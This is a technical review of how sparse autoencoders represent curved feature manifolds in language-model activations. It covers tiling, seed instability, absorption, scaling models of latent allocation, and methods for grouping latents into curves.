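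The second step determines each latent's receptive field, the region of activation space where the latent is active. For ReLU and JumpReLU this region is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. For TopK it consists of pyramids that widen outwards from a common tip, because a latent's activity depends on how its value ranks against the others. Hindupur and colleagues conclude that ReLU and JumpReLU suit concepts that a flat boundary can separate from the rest, and that TopK suits concepts that differ in angle and all need the same number of dimensions.

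A flat boundary can cut off any arc of a circle of fixed radius, so a single ReLU latent can detect "Thursday". But if the circle is centred on the origin, a single latent can't detect whether any weekday is present, because a half-space that contains the whole circle also contains its centre, which is where the activation lies when no weekday is present. Representing the whole circle therefore takes several latents, even without a sparsity constraint.

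Varying strength is also a problem for narrow arcs. The eight latents with raised thresholds are active when w·x exceeds 0.71, where w has length 1. If the weekday has a strength of 0.6, every latent stays off, even when the point lies exactly along its direction. At a strength of 2, each latent is active up to 69° from its direction instead of 45°. TopK avoids this when the circle is the only feature in the activation, because doubling the strength doubles every latent's score and leaves the ranking unchanged. In a real activation, TopK also ranks the circle's latents against those for other features, so it could select none of the latents for a faint weekday.

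Hindupur and colleagues tested separability on six clusters of points in a plane, spaced 60° apart and alternately at distances 1 and 3 from the origin. The three far clusters form a triangle with the near ones inside it, so no straight line can separate a near cluster from all the others. They used F1, which is 1 for a perfect detector, to score how well individual latents picked out a cluster. ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored 1 on a far cluster but never more than 0.5 on a near one. TopK latents had middling scores on both kinds of cluster. Latents in SpaDE, their own design, which measures distances to learned points, scored 1 on both.

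A second test used five clusters in 128 dimensions, with intrinsic dimensions from 6 to 126. TopK used the same number of latents for each cluster, and it explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than the cluster's dimension. ReLU and JumpReLU used more latents for the clusters that needed more. Feature manifolds present a similar problem, because a circle, a helix and a plain direction need different numbers of latents. A fixed k may therefore be too small for one activation and larger than necessary for another.

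These tests are stronger evidence for the general argument than for any prediction about circles. Each data point belonged to only one cluster, while a real activation is a sum of several features, and Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only mutually exclusive concepts. When an activation is a sum of features, k limits the total number of active latents, so a TopK SAE can use two latents for a circle and one for a feature that is a single direction.

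Bhalla and colleagues looked for the same differences in their SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B. They sampled points from the three-dimensional space around the weekday circle, passed them through each SAE and coloured each point by its most active latent. The latents divided the space roughly by day, into sectors around a centre for TopK and regions with flat boundaries for the L1 design. Bhalla and colleagues link these patterns to the encoders' assumptions. The plots are only loose support, because they show the strongest latent at each point and leave out any others that are active. A diluted code with, for example, six latents active at every point would look just as neatly divided.

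## What trained sparse autoencoders do with curved features

To measure how well an SAE recovers a curve, researchers need to know which part of each activation comes from that curve. Nobody knows this for a language model, so Bhalla and colleagues began with artificial activations built from known manifolds.

### A benchmark with known answers

The benchmark has eight types of manifold: line segments, circles, flat discs, spheres, helices, Möbius strips, tori (doughnut surfaces) and Swiss rolls (sheets rolled into a spiral). Each type has six variants, which makes 48 manifolds. Their embedding dimensions range from 1 for a segment to 4 for a torus, and each manifold lies in its own random subspace of a 128-dimensional space. Each artificial activation is the sum of four points, one from each of four randomly chosen manifolds, plus a small amount of noise.

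The researchers centred every manifold on the origin and rescaled it to the same average size, since otherwise the SAE would concentrate on the largest ones. Rescaling also makes the six circles identical, because they differed only in radius, and the same is true of the spheres, discs and segments. The embedding dimensions add up to 126, so all 48 manifolds would just fit into 128 dimensions at right angles to one another. Their subspaces are random and therefore overlap, but the crowding is probably much milder than in a language model.

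Bhalla and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents on two million of these activations, with k set to nine values from 3 to 25. They then tested for subspace capture with a score called restricted R². For each manifold, they took the activations that contain it and picked n decoder directions one by one, each time taking the direction that explained most of the remaining variance in the manifold's true contribution. They set all other latents to zero, decoded the rest, and compared the result m̂ with the true contribution m:

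R² = 1 − Σ‖m − m̂‖² / Σ‖m − m̄‖²,

where m̄ is the average contribution. A score near 1 when n equals the embedding dimension indicates capture.

Two other measures describe how the latents cover a manifold. Support size is the number of latents active on at least 10% of its points, after removing each latent's weakest activations. Receptive field spread is the average distance between the points where a latent is active, divided by the average distance between all the manifold's points. It is near 0 for a latent that responds to one small patch and near 1 for a latent that responds everywhere. A manifold's spread is the median over its latents.

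### What changes as k rises

Restricted R² peaks near k = 4. As k rises, Bhalla and colleagues observe first shattering, where unrelated manifolds share latents, then capture, and finally dilution.

However, the couplings between latents, which measure how much one latent's activity depends on another's, suggest a higher k. The latents separate most clearly into one block per manifold when k is about 8 to 16.

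Counting dimensions also supports the higher range. The average embedding dimension is about 2.6, so four manifolds need around ten independent directions. At k = 4, only one latent per manifold is active on average, which isn't enough to use a whole group at every point. Restricted R² can still peak at k = 4 because it averages over points and doesn't require the selected latents to be active together. As k rises, the SAE can divide each contribution among more latents, which lowers the score of any small group even if the full reconstruction improves.

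The score can also be misleading because the latents that TopK keeps are almost always positive. TopK keeps the largest values, and there are 512 to choose from. An SAE can therefore reconstruct a centred circle perfectly with two opposite pairs of latents, but restricted R² with n = 2 would be only 0.5, because the selection takes one latent from each pair and each of these is zero on the opposite half of the circle. Adding more latents may not help, because the first two directions already span the plane and leave no variance for the selection to explain. A low score at the embedding dimension is therefore weak evidence of fragmentation.

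Support size can fail in a different way, because it counts only latents active on at least 10% of a manifold. If twelve latents shatter a circle evenly, each is active on 8.3% of it, so the support size is zero. This could matter in the benchmark, which has 512 latents for 48 manifolds, or about eleven each.

### Curves in Llama 3.1 8B

For the language model, Bhalla and colleagues trained their five kinds of SAE on layer 19 activations from 500 million tokens of The Pile, a large text collection. Each SAE had 8 or 16 latents per activation dimension. The main analysis includes only SAEs that explain more than 85% of the variance, which 16 of the 25 SAEs they list do.

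The restricted R² procedure was applied to the template prompts for variables such as weekdays, years and colours. Averaged over manifolds and SAEs, the variance explained kept rising as latents were added, and levelled off only well beyond the embedding dimension. This was interpreted as dilution. In partial reconstructions, each added latent filled in a local stretch of the curve, so the SAE approximated it with straight pieces.

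The rising score is evidence against compact capture, but it is consistent with both dilution and shattering, because reconstructing a shattered curve also takes all its latents. The problem with signs applies here too. The prompts also differ in more than their position on the curve, and without a known true contribution, we can't rule out that some of the later latents are reconstructing those differences.

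The tuning curves are better evidence of overlap. Bhalla and colleagues plotted the activations of the top ten latents in each SAE against the year. The activations rose and fell smoothly over limited ranges, and several latents covered the same years. Most SAEs also had latents for the decade and latents for the final digit, which were active once every ten years.

This division fits the helical shape of the model's activations for years. If each turn of the helix spans ten years, a latent whose direction points across the helix responds at the same place on every turn. To separate decades, a latent's direction must have a component along the helix's axis.

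But shared digits could produce this pattern, just as they could produce the helix itself. Llama 3.1's tokenizer normally splits numbers into groups of up to three digits, so 1987 becomes "198", which gives the decade, and "7", the final digit. Since the researchers recorded activations at the last token, a final-digit latent might just detect the token "7". Repeating the test with years written out in words would help separate the two explanations.

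### The same curve in different SAEs

Bhalla and colleagues also compared the latents of different SAEs using optimal transport, which matches two sets of items so that the total difference between matched items is as small as possible. When they matched latents by decoder direction, the SAEs aligned weakly. Matching by activations on random text was slightly more consistent but still showed no clear alignment. When they used only activations at points on one manifold, the SAEs aligned strongly. They conclude that SAEs share the geometry of the manifold but not the individual latents.

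Some of this agreement is unavoidable. As Bhalla and colleagues point out, an SAE that reconstructs activations well must preserve their geometry in its latent values. Two good SAEs should therefore place the same weekdays close together, however they divide up the circle. The prompts for one manifold also vary much less than random text, which makes matching easier. A useful baseline would be a set of latents with random directions in the manifold's subspace. If those aligned just as well, the strong alignment would be weak evidence about what SAEs learn.

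### Dependence on the training seed

A stricter comparison keeps an SAE's design and training data fixed and changes only the random seed that sets its initial weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with 131,000 latents this way on an MLP in Llama 3 8B. They matched latents between seeds once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction, and counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Only 30% of the latents were shared. They also trained nine SAEs on Pythia 160M, a smaller model, and about 35% of the latents in each had no match in any of the other eight.

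Paulo and Belrose suggested that SAEs trained with different seeds might "linearize" nonlinear features in different ways. Bhalla and colleagues argue similarly that a manifold has many equally valid bases and tilings, so SAEs can learn different latents without being wrong. They infer this from the geometry and didn't compare SAEs trained with different seeds on the manifolds they found in Llama.

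Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed measurements in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on layer 7 of GPT-2 and measured how often each latent reappeared in the other SAEs. They counted a latent as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the latent's own. They call a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the other SAEs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%.

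| SAE | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Unstable latents | Stable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.7% | 52.3% |

The main directions spanned by the unstable latents in one SAE also account for most of the unstable latents in another, so these latents are not random noise. Gerasimov and colleagues therefore suggest that SAEs trained from different seeds learn different bases for the same region of activation space.

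That region is far larger than the subspace of a single curve. The unstable latents have an effective rank (a measure of how many dimensions they use) of about 450 to 500. This is 59–65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, compared with about 80% for the stable latents. Many small manifolds could fill such a region, but so could many unrelated directions.

Gerasimov and colleagues also tested the idea on artificial data with 100 features in 32 dimensions. Eighty had unrelated directions and twenty lay in one plane. SAEs recovered nearly all of the eighty under every seed, but the latents for the other twenty reappeared only about 25% of the time. Crowding features into a plane is therefore enough to make latents unstable. But these were separate features that could be active together, whereas a point on a circle has only one angle. Gerasimov and colleagues say the experiment doesn't prove that all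 unstable latents in real models arise this way.

Different tilings of a simple circle, such as the weekday circle, can't explain why so many latents have no match at the 0.7 threshold, unless the latents also point partly out of the circle's plane. Suppose one SAE covers the circle with four evenly spaced directions and another uses the same four directions rotated by any angle. Every direction in the plane is within 45° of one of the four, so every latent has a match with a cosine similarity of at least 0.707 and counts as shared. With more latents, the matches would be even closer. Surfaces and curves that span more dimensions leave more room for mismatches.

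Rare features are another possible explanation. An SAE trains on fewer examples of a rare feature, so its starting weights may matter more. The unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones, and they responded mostly to word fragments, punctuation and other surface patterns. Removing them had little effect on reconstruction or on GPT-2's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones. But a shortage of data doesn't fully account for the results, because the unstable share levelled off at about 8% even after 10 billion training tokens.

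There is some direct evidence that the random seed affects how well autoencoders recover manifolds. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) tests autoencoders that switch whole groups of directions on or off together, using artificial manifolds and ten seeds. The autoencoders almost always recovered segments, spheres, helices and tori well, but their results on other shapes varied from seed to seed. These tests don't show how much of the instability in ordinary SAEs comes from curves. To find out, researchers could train SAEs with many seeds and check whether the latents for weekdays or years are less stable than other latents that are active equally often.

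### Massive activations

Some instability comes from a single straight direction. Language models produce extremely large activations at a few positions, often the first token of a text. Delisle and Tan (2026) found in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that these can put nearly all the variance along the first principal component. One latent could reconstruct that component, but TopK SAEs typically split it among dozens of latents whose contributions in other directions cancel out. Different seeds produce different sets of latents, and at most 2.6% of these latents have a match in another SAE.

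Delisle and Tan call these latents "tiles", though they cover a line rather than a curve. They arise partly because the TopK training objective doesn't penalize the large latent values that this arrangement requires. When Delisle and Tan added a penalty on latent values for GPT-2, the share of the 50 most important latents that reappeared under another seed rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no change in reconstruction error.

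Delisle and Tan ranked latents by how much removing each one harmed the model's predictions. In GPT-2, about 47 of the top 50 had no match in an autoencoder trained with another seed, which complicates the claim by Gerasimov and colleagues that stable latents matter most. Both results can hold if a few very influential latents are unstable but most unstable latents matter little. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random samples of latents, which would contain few of the very influential ones.

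Massive activations don't explain seed dependence in general. The latents that reconstruct the first component make up only about 1% of those in use. Even when Delisle and Tan removed this component before training, only 44–68% of all latents reappeared.

They probably had little effect on the tuning curves that Bhalla and colleagues measured either. In Llama 3.1 8B, the first component accounts for 97% of the variance at layer 16 with the first position included, but 3% without it. The latents that reconstruct this component are active almost only at the start of the text, whereas Bhalla and colleagues measured their manifolds at the last token of each prompt.

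The figures for variance explained are more vulnerable. Delisle and Tan show that if an SAE reconstructs the first component almost perfectly, then

unexplained share of the other variance ≈ unexplained share of all variance / (1 − w₁),

where w₁ is the first component's share of the variance. The 97% comes from sequences of about 78 tokens on average, while Bhalla and colleagues used sequences of 4,096, in which first positions are much rarer. Scaling the figure accordingly gives a w₁ of roughly 35%. An SAE that explains 85% of all variance would then explain only about 77% of the rest. This is a rough estimate for a nearby layer, and it applies only if Bhalla and colleagues included the first position when they calculated variance explained. It would make the SAEs somewhat worse than they appear, but it wouldn't change the shape of a tuning curve.

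### Feature splitting and absorption

Feature splitting occurs when a larger SAE replaces one latent with several more specific ones, such as "algebra" and "geometry" in place of "mathematics". In feature absorption, a latent for a general property stays inactive on some inputs that have the property, because a more specific latent has taken over its direction. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that tiling partly explains both. They measured latents with narrow ranges on known manifolds, but they inferred the link to splitting and absorption elsewhere.

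Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) show in *A is for Absorption* that absorption can occur without curves. They gave four features perpendicular directions in a 50-dimensional space and trained an SAE with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE learned all four correctly. They then changed the data so that feature 1 appeared only with feature 0. The latent for feature 0 switched off whenever feature 1 appeared, and the latent for feature 1 pointed along the sum of the two directions.

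The sparsity penalty encourages this. If both features have strength 1, two separate latents have values that add up to 2. A single latent along the sum of the two directions gives the same reconstruction with a value of only √2, about 1.41, and reduces the number of active latents from two to one.

Chanin and colleagues found the same behaviour in Gemma 2 2B. One SAE latent was active on most tokens that start with S, but not on "short". A latent for the word "short" was active instead, and its decoder direction contained a small part of the "starts with S" direction. Removing that part eliminated most of the "short" latent's effect on the model's ability to name the first letter.

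A first letter isn't a continuous variable, so a feature manifold is an unlikely explanation here. Tuning curves can also help distinguish a manifold from absorption, because neighbouring latents on a curve should take over gradually as the value changes, while absorption should leave a gap at one specific case with no gradual change around it.

Tiling and absorption could both affect the same variable. Suppose a latent for the 1980s is active for every year of the decade except 1984, because a latent for Orwell's novel has absorbed its direction there. The decade latent would be part of a tiling, and the gap at 1984 would come from absorption. Looking for such gaps in the tuning curves for years would be a direct way to separate the two effects.

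A third possible explanation is the training objective. *C2R* (2026) attributes splitting and absorption to sparsity rules that treat each activation separately, so training doesn't encourage an SAE to use the same latents for similar inputs. Adding a penalty for inconsistent choices reduced both problems without harming reconstruction. This shows that the objective matters, but it doesn't rule out a contribution from curves, since an SAE can easily make inconsistent choices along a curve.

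### Automatic labels

Researchers often use a language model to describe what a latent detects, based on texts that activate it. They then score the description by whether it predicts where the latent is active in new text. Bhalla and colleagues argue that such descriptions fail because a latent that covers part of a manifold makes sense only alongside the other latents that cover it. They didn't measure the quality of descriptions for the manifolds they studied.

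Such a label could be wrong about when the latent is active, or it could be right but leave out the latent's place on the curve. The label "mentions of Tuesday" would be accurate for a latent on the weekday circle and would score well, even though it doesn't mention the circle. The manifold account mainly predicts this kind of omission, which the usual scores don't detect. Low scores are more likely when a latent covers a vague or irregular range, as in a diluted code.

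The label scores don't isolate the effect of curves. Gerasimov and colleagues found that stable latents had better labels than unstable ones, with 4.5 times as many perfect scores. But the unstable latents were also rarer and responded more to surface patterns, and either difference could make them harder to describe. Paulo and Belrose found that some latents with no match in an autoencoder trained with another seed still had excellent labels. One such latent, which responded to definite articles and similar words in legal language, scored 0.91 out of 1.

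A high score doesn't prove that a latent is meaningful either. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, and some labels still scored well even though almost none of the latents were stable.

Massive activations cause some poor labels. When Delisle and Tan removed the first component before training, the average label score for the 100 most important latents in Pythia 1.4B rose from 0.55 to 0.73, where 0.5 is chance. But the scores fell in Llama 3.1 8B, the model in which Bhalla and colleagues studied manifolds.

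## Whether larger autoencoders find new features or subdivide old curves

Researchers train larger SAEs partly in the hope of finding rarer features. But an SAE can also lower its loss by adding latents to a curve it already represents, as the circle example showed. It could therefore grow from thousands of latents to millions and use most of the new ones to divide a few common curves into finer pieces. Michaud and colleagues worked out when this would happen, using a model they adapted from Brill's 2024 work on neural scaling.

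### Dividing a budget of latents

The model treats an SAE's N latents as a budget. Feature i occurs with frequency pᵢ and gets nᵢ latents, and the SAE has "discovered" it if it gets at least one. If L(n) is the average loss (reconstruction error plus sparsity penalty) on a feature with n latents, the total loss is

p₁L(n₁) + p₂L(n₂) + …, where n₁ + n₂ + … = N.

Splitting the loss into one term per feature requires three assumptions. Each latent is active only when one particular feature is present, its decoder direction lies in that feature's subspace, and the subspaces of different features are at right angles, so their squared errors add up. The third assumption can't hold exactly in a language model with superposition, because the subspaces overlap. The sparsity penalty must also be a sum over latents, as it is in L1 and JumpReLU SAEs. TopK SAEs don't meet this requirement because all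 their latents share a single limit of k active latents.

Michaud and colleagues then number the features from most to least frequent and assume two power laws:

pᵢ ∝ 1/i^(1+α) and L(n) ∝ 1/n^β.

A larger α makes frequency drop faster from common features to rare ones, and a larger β makes a feature's loss fall faster as latents are added. Both exponents are positive, and every feature has the same L.

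At the best division, one more latent lowers the total loss equally wherever it goes. The slope of 1/n^β is proportional to 1/n^(1+β), so pᵢ/nᵢ^(1+β) must be the same for every feature. Solving for nᵢ gives

nᵢ = K/i^γ, with γ = (1 + α)/(1 + β),

where K is the number of latents for the most frequent feature. The allocation falls to about one latent at i = K^(1/γ), and the SAE misses anything rarer. The number of discovered features D is therefore about K^(1/γ).

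How K grows with N depends on whether the sum 1 + 1/2^γ + 1/3^γ + … has a limit:

- **α below β.** Here γ is below 1 and the sum has no limit. Adding up the allocations gives D ≈ (1 − γ)N, so discovered features grow in proportion to N. With α = 0.5 and β = 1, for example, the SAE finds about one feature for every four latents at any size.
- **β below α.** Here γ is above 1 and the sum approaches a constant. K is then a fixed share of N, and D grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)).

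With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, that last exponent is 0.7, so ten times as many latents capture about five times as many features, and a thousand times as many latents capture about 126 times as many. The formula assigns about 34% of all latents to the single most frequent feature and 71% to the top ten, however large the SAE is. Michaud and colleagues call this regime pathological. In one of their simulations, 100 million latents captured only 3 million features.

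A plot of total loss against N wouldn't reveal the problem, because the loss falls as a smooth power law in both regimes, with the smaller of α and β as its exponent.

### What one manifold does with extra latents

To measure L(n), Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on one artificial manifold at a time. On hollow spheres, where every point is the same distance from the origin, the loss fell gradually as they added latents. For the higher-dimensional spheres, it had not levelled off by 10,000 latents. For spheres of six to eight dimensions, β was about 0.05 between 100 and 10,000 latents. A hundredfold increase in latents therefore lowers the loss by only about 21%, but an SAE could keep lowering its loss this way on a very common feature.

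When the distance from the origin varied, for example between 0.5 and 2, the loss instead levelled off at about twice as many latents as the manifold has dimensions. This happened with both ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs. They probably learned a basis with two opposite latents per dimension, since latent values can't be negative.

Michaud and colleagues think the strongest argument against the pathological regime is probably that real features vary in strength, so their points lie at different distances from the origin. If each feature stops benefiting after a few latents, the remaining latents are best used for new features.

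It is less clear why varying strength has this effect. The loss function alone doesn't explain it, because doubling a point's distance from the origin also doubles its ideal latent values. Eight directions around a circle therefore give a smaller L1 penalty than four at every distance.

A possible reason is that the encoder's thresholds are fixed. The eight latents with raised thresholds in the circle example all stay off when the feature is faint. When it is strong, their values are too large, so they reconstruct a point at distance 2 from the origin at a distance of about 6. Four latents with thresholds of zero exactly reconstruct points at every distance. Researchers could test this conjecture with TopK SAEs, which have no fixed thresholds. If it is right, TopK SAEs should keep absorbing latents even when the distance varies.

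Real curves may also have room for more latents than these toy manifolds. Michaud and colleagues are unsure what happens when a curve ripples through many dimensions, as the curve for Haiku's character count does. If the limit were two latents per dimension, a curve that spans six dimensions would have room for twelve, compared with four for a plain circle.

### Estimating the exponents

To estimate α, Michaud and colleagues ranked the latents by how often they are active in two SAEs from Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of SAEs for Gemma 2. Between the 100th and the 10,000th latent, the slope of frequency against rank on logarithmic axes was −0.74 in an SAE with 16,000 latents and −0.57 in one with 32,000. They concluded that α would be about 0.5 to 0.7 if each latent matched one feature.

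This doesn't follow from the paper's own definition. If frequency is proportional to 1/i^(1+α), the slope is −(1 + α), so slopes of −0.74 and −0.57 give α values of −0.26 and −0.43. Any negative α is below β, which puts the SAE in the benign regime. Strictly, the model doesn't allow a negative α, because the frequencies of infinitely many features would then sum to infinity, so the slopes could hold only over a limited range.

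Michaud and colleagues tried a second way to estimate α, which they call highly speculative. If a language model's loss falls with size because larger models learn rarer features, its scaling exponent could stand in for α. Published values of this exponent are 0.07 and 0.34.

| Basis for α | α | Growth in features for ten times the latents, if β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Latent frequencies, as Michaud and colleagues read them | 0.5 to 0.7 | 5.0 to 4.1 times |
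| Latent frequencies, by the model's definition | −0.43 to −0.26 | 10 times |
| Scaling of language models | 0.07 and 0.34 | 9.6 and 6.1 times |

Latent frequencies are a poor guide to feature frequencies, as Michaud and colleagues point out, because tiling and absorption change how often each latent is active. The measured curve can still be compared with the pathological regime's prediction. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, about 5,500 of the 16,000 latents would belong to the most frequent feature. If all its values were equally common, those latents would be active about equally often. The measured slope of −0.74 instead means that frequency falls about nineteenfold between the 100th and the 5,500th latent. Some values of a real feature are more common than others, which would explain part of the drop, but there is no sign in the measurement of one feature taking up a third of the SAE's latents.

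The total loss provides some evidence about β. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to 844 Gemma Scope SAEs across every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. About five-sixths of the way through the models, the exponent for SAE size was within about 0.03 of 0.181, the value OpenAI researchers found for GPT-4 at the same relative depth. In the allocation model, this exponent is the smaller of α and β, so a β of 0.05 would be too low for these layers. The comparison is loose because the exponent describes reconstruction error at a fixed number of active latents, without a sparsity penalty, and because it was lower in the middle layers.

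Zaher and colleagues also trained TopK SAEs on 150 artificial manifolds with intrinsic dimensions from 4 to 16. Among those with at least seven dimensions, intrinsic dimension alone explained 82% of the variation in how fast the error fell as the SAE grew, while curvature explained 9%. So features probably don't all have the same L(n). A plain direction needs only one latent, and if the most common features are mostly plain directions, they can't take up a large share of the SAE's latents.

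### Looking for crowded latents

If an SAE places many latents along one curve, latents next to each other on the curve should have very similar decoder directions. Michaud and colleagues therefore found each latent's nearest neighbour, the other latent whose decoder direction has the highest cosine similarity with its own.

In Gemma Scope SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, these similarities were well above what random directions would give, but few were extremely high. Some SAEs had between 10 and 100 latents with a similarity above 0.97. In one SAE with 262,000 latents, every latent above that threshold had a dead neighbour, which stayed inactive across more than 250 million tokens, so those pairs don't divide a curve. Many of the live latents responded to single digits or letters. Michaud and colleagues wonder whether the SAE began to tile a manifold during training and then lost one latent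 of each pair because the sparsity penalty discouraged using both.

They also trained an SAE with 7,680 latents on InceptionV1, an image classifier, using an L1 penalty. A meaningful fraction of its latents had very similar neighbours. These latents could be tiles on a curve, but they could also be duplicates, because the L1 penalty is the same whether one latent has a value of 1 or two identical latents have values of 0.5 each.

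Decoder directions can't show whether neighbouring latents are duplicates or tiles that cover different parts of a curve. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) proves that two latents can have identical directions and completely dissimilar activations, or perpendicular directions and identical activations, even in an SAE that reconstructs its inputs perfectly. Plotting the latents' activations would help, because duplicates should be active on the same inputs and tiles on adjacent values of the variable.

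The low similarities in Gemma Scope don't rule out tiling either. A circle needs 26 evenly spaced latents before neighbours reach a similarity of 0.97, and latents can spread out much more in higher dimensions. If 10,000 latents point in random directions in an eight-dimensional subspace, the typical nearest neighbour has a similarity of only about 0.94, and even spacing would lower it further. The check is therefore fairly sensitive to crowded circles but could miss the high-dimensional spheres that absorbed the most latents in the toy runs.

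### The part that SAEs leave unexplained

The error that remains as SAEs grow is another clue to what the extra latents do. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied this error, which researchers were already calling "dark matter", in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted a linear map to predict an SAE's error vector from the original activation. The map explained 15% to 72% of the error's variance, depending on the SAE, and they called the rest nonlinear error.

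In the middle layers of Gemma 2, the linearly predictable error shrank as the SAEs grew. The nonlinear error stayed roughly constant for a fixed number of active latents. In other layers, the nonlinear error fell somewhat. Engels, Smith and Tegmark suggest that the linearly predictable error contains features the SAE hasn't learned yet, so its decline is some evidence that larger SAEs find new features.

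Their follow-up tests support this only modestly. An SAE trained on the predictable error left 54% of its variance unexplained, compared with 59% for one trained on the nonlinear error, and its latents were slightly easier to interpret. Larger SAEs also had the most trouble with the same tokens as smaller ones. When the researchers replaced the encoder with a step-by-step search for better latent values, total unexplained variance fell by 3–5%, but the nonlinear error hardly changed, so a weak encoder isn't its main source.

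If twelve latents tile a circle, nearly all of the resulting error would count as nonlinear, because a linear map can predict only about 2% of it. Doubling the number of latents would cut that error by three-quarters. If larger SAEs mainly tiled curves more finely, the nonlinear error should therefore fall with size, and in these middle layers it didn't. Larger SAEs could still be adding latents to old curves, because tiling error may be too small a part of the total to notice, and a diluted code can add latents to a circle that it already reconstructs perfectly.

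Curvature might still contribute to the constant part of the error. In the artificial tests by Zaher and colleagues, SAEs reconstructed flat manifolds almost perfectly, while curvature was the best predictor of the error left at the largest size, 4,096 latents. In Gemma 2, they could estimate the error floor at only six layers. Layers with more curvature had higher floors but also higher intrinsic dimension, so the two effects are hard to separate.

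### Which latents survive in larger SAEs

A larger autoencoder can have more live latents without having found more features. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) found that the number of live latents in transcoders, relatives of the SAE that predict a layer's output from its input, grew almost in proportion to their size, and attributes this growth to feature splitting. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents has a lower combined loss than the best dictionary of two latents, yet recovers no additional features.

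The sparsity penalty also affects the feature count. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) tested SAEs on small networks trained on three logical tasks, whose simplicity limits the number of meaningful features. As the SAEs grew, the feature count levelled off when the L1 penalty was strong enough but kept rising when it was weak. These tasks have no continuous variables, so a rising count isn't by itself a sign of curves.

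Matching latents between SAEs of different sizes gives more direct evidence. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two models that turn texts into single vectors. They assume that every feature is one direction, and predict that larger SAEs keep the common features and add rarer ones. About 70% of the decoder directions in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match (cosine similarity of at least 0.7) in every larger SAE. The larger SAEs had about as many broad features as the smaller ones, plus a longer tail of specific ones.

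A subdivided curve could pass the direction test too. If an SAE goes from 8 to 24 latents on a circle, every old direction still has a new one within 7.5°, a similarity of at least 0.99. Matching activations is more informative, because subdividing a curve narrows each latent's range. In the two models, 60% and 66% of the latents survived in every larger SAE with an activation correlation of at least 0.7. For ideal tuning curves that fall in a straight line from their peak, the correlation would stay above 0.7 if the range shrank to a third, but would drop to about 0.26 if it shrank in proportion to the 32-fold increase in SAE size. Most of the surviving latents therefore can't have narrowed in proportion to SAE size.

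But Peng and colleagues didn't look for curves, and a vector for a whole text may contain fewer curves than activations at single tokens do. The 4,096 latents also correspond to only about 3% of those in the largest SAE, so we can't infer from their survival how many of the other 97% represent new features.

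## Finding curves among the latents of a trained autoencoder

If researchers could tell which latents belong to the same curve, they could count that curve once, however many latents it takes up. They can identify those latents for weekdays or years by using labelled prompts. But nobody has a list of all the variables a language model stores, so a more ambitious approach is to look for groups of latents first and then work out what they represent.

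### Grouping latents by direction

Engels and colleagues search for such groups in four steps:

1. Compute the cosine similarity between every pair of decoder directions, and put latents with similar directions into the same group.
2. Run a large sample of activations through the SAE. For each one, set every latent outside the group to zero and decode the rest. Skip activations for which the whole group is inactive.
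3. Apply PCA to these partial reconstructions.
4. Check the resulting plots, by eye or with a score, for shapes that need more than one dimension.

The second step separates the curve from most of the other features in the activation.

The first step relies on the sparsity penalty, which tends to make a large SAE spread many latents around a circle, so that neighbouring latents have similar directions. The latents for Monday and Thursday may have little similarity in direction, but they are connected through the latents for Tuesday and Wednesday, each of which is similar to its neighbours.

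For Mistral 7B, the researchers linked each of the 65,536 latents in a layer 8 SAE to its two nearest neighbours and dropped links with a similarity below 0.5. The latents still connected formed about 2,700 groups of 2 to 1,000. For GPT-2, they divided about 25,000 latents from layer 7 into 1,000 groups using spectral clustering, which splits a network of similarities where its links are weakest.

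The groups depend on the similarity threshold. At 0.5, seven latents spaced evenly around a circle stay together because neighbours have a similarity of 0.62, but five are separated because theirs is only 0.31. This search would therefore miss a circle that an SAE covered with two opposite pairs of latents. When Engels and colleagues varied the threshold, low values merged all the latents into one group and high values left each latent alone, but the weekday group appeared over a fairly wide range in between.

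They also argue that different groups span nearly perpendicular subspaces, because latents in different groups have low similarity. This doesn't follow for larger groups, because a direction can have a similarity of just 0.5 with each of four perpendicular directions and still lie entirely in the subspace they span.

In a test on artificial data, the method recovered two circles in perpendicular planes almost exactly. The test was easy because each data point lay on only one circle and the researchers set the algorithm to find two groups.

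### Testing whether a group is one feature

A group may span several dimensions just because it contains several unrelated features. Engels and colleagues therefore test whether the group's reconstructions are reducible, which means that some rotation and shift splits each point f into two parts, a and b, that meet one of two conditions:

- **Separable.** The two parts are statistically independent, so p(a, b) = p(a)p(b).
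- **Mixture.** The points divide into two sets that don't overlap, and b is zero throughout one of them.

Real data rarely meet either condition exactly, so the researchers replace the conditions with scores. The separability index is

S(f) = the minimum of I(a; b) over all rotations,

where I is the mutual information, the number of bits that one part reveals about the other. It is zero for independent parts. The ε-mixture index is

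M(f) = the maximum over v and c of P(|v·f + c| < ε√E[(v·f + c)²]).

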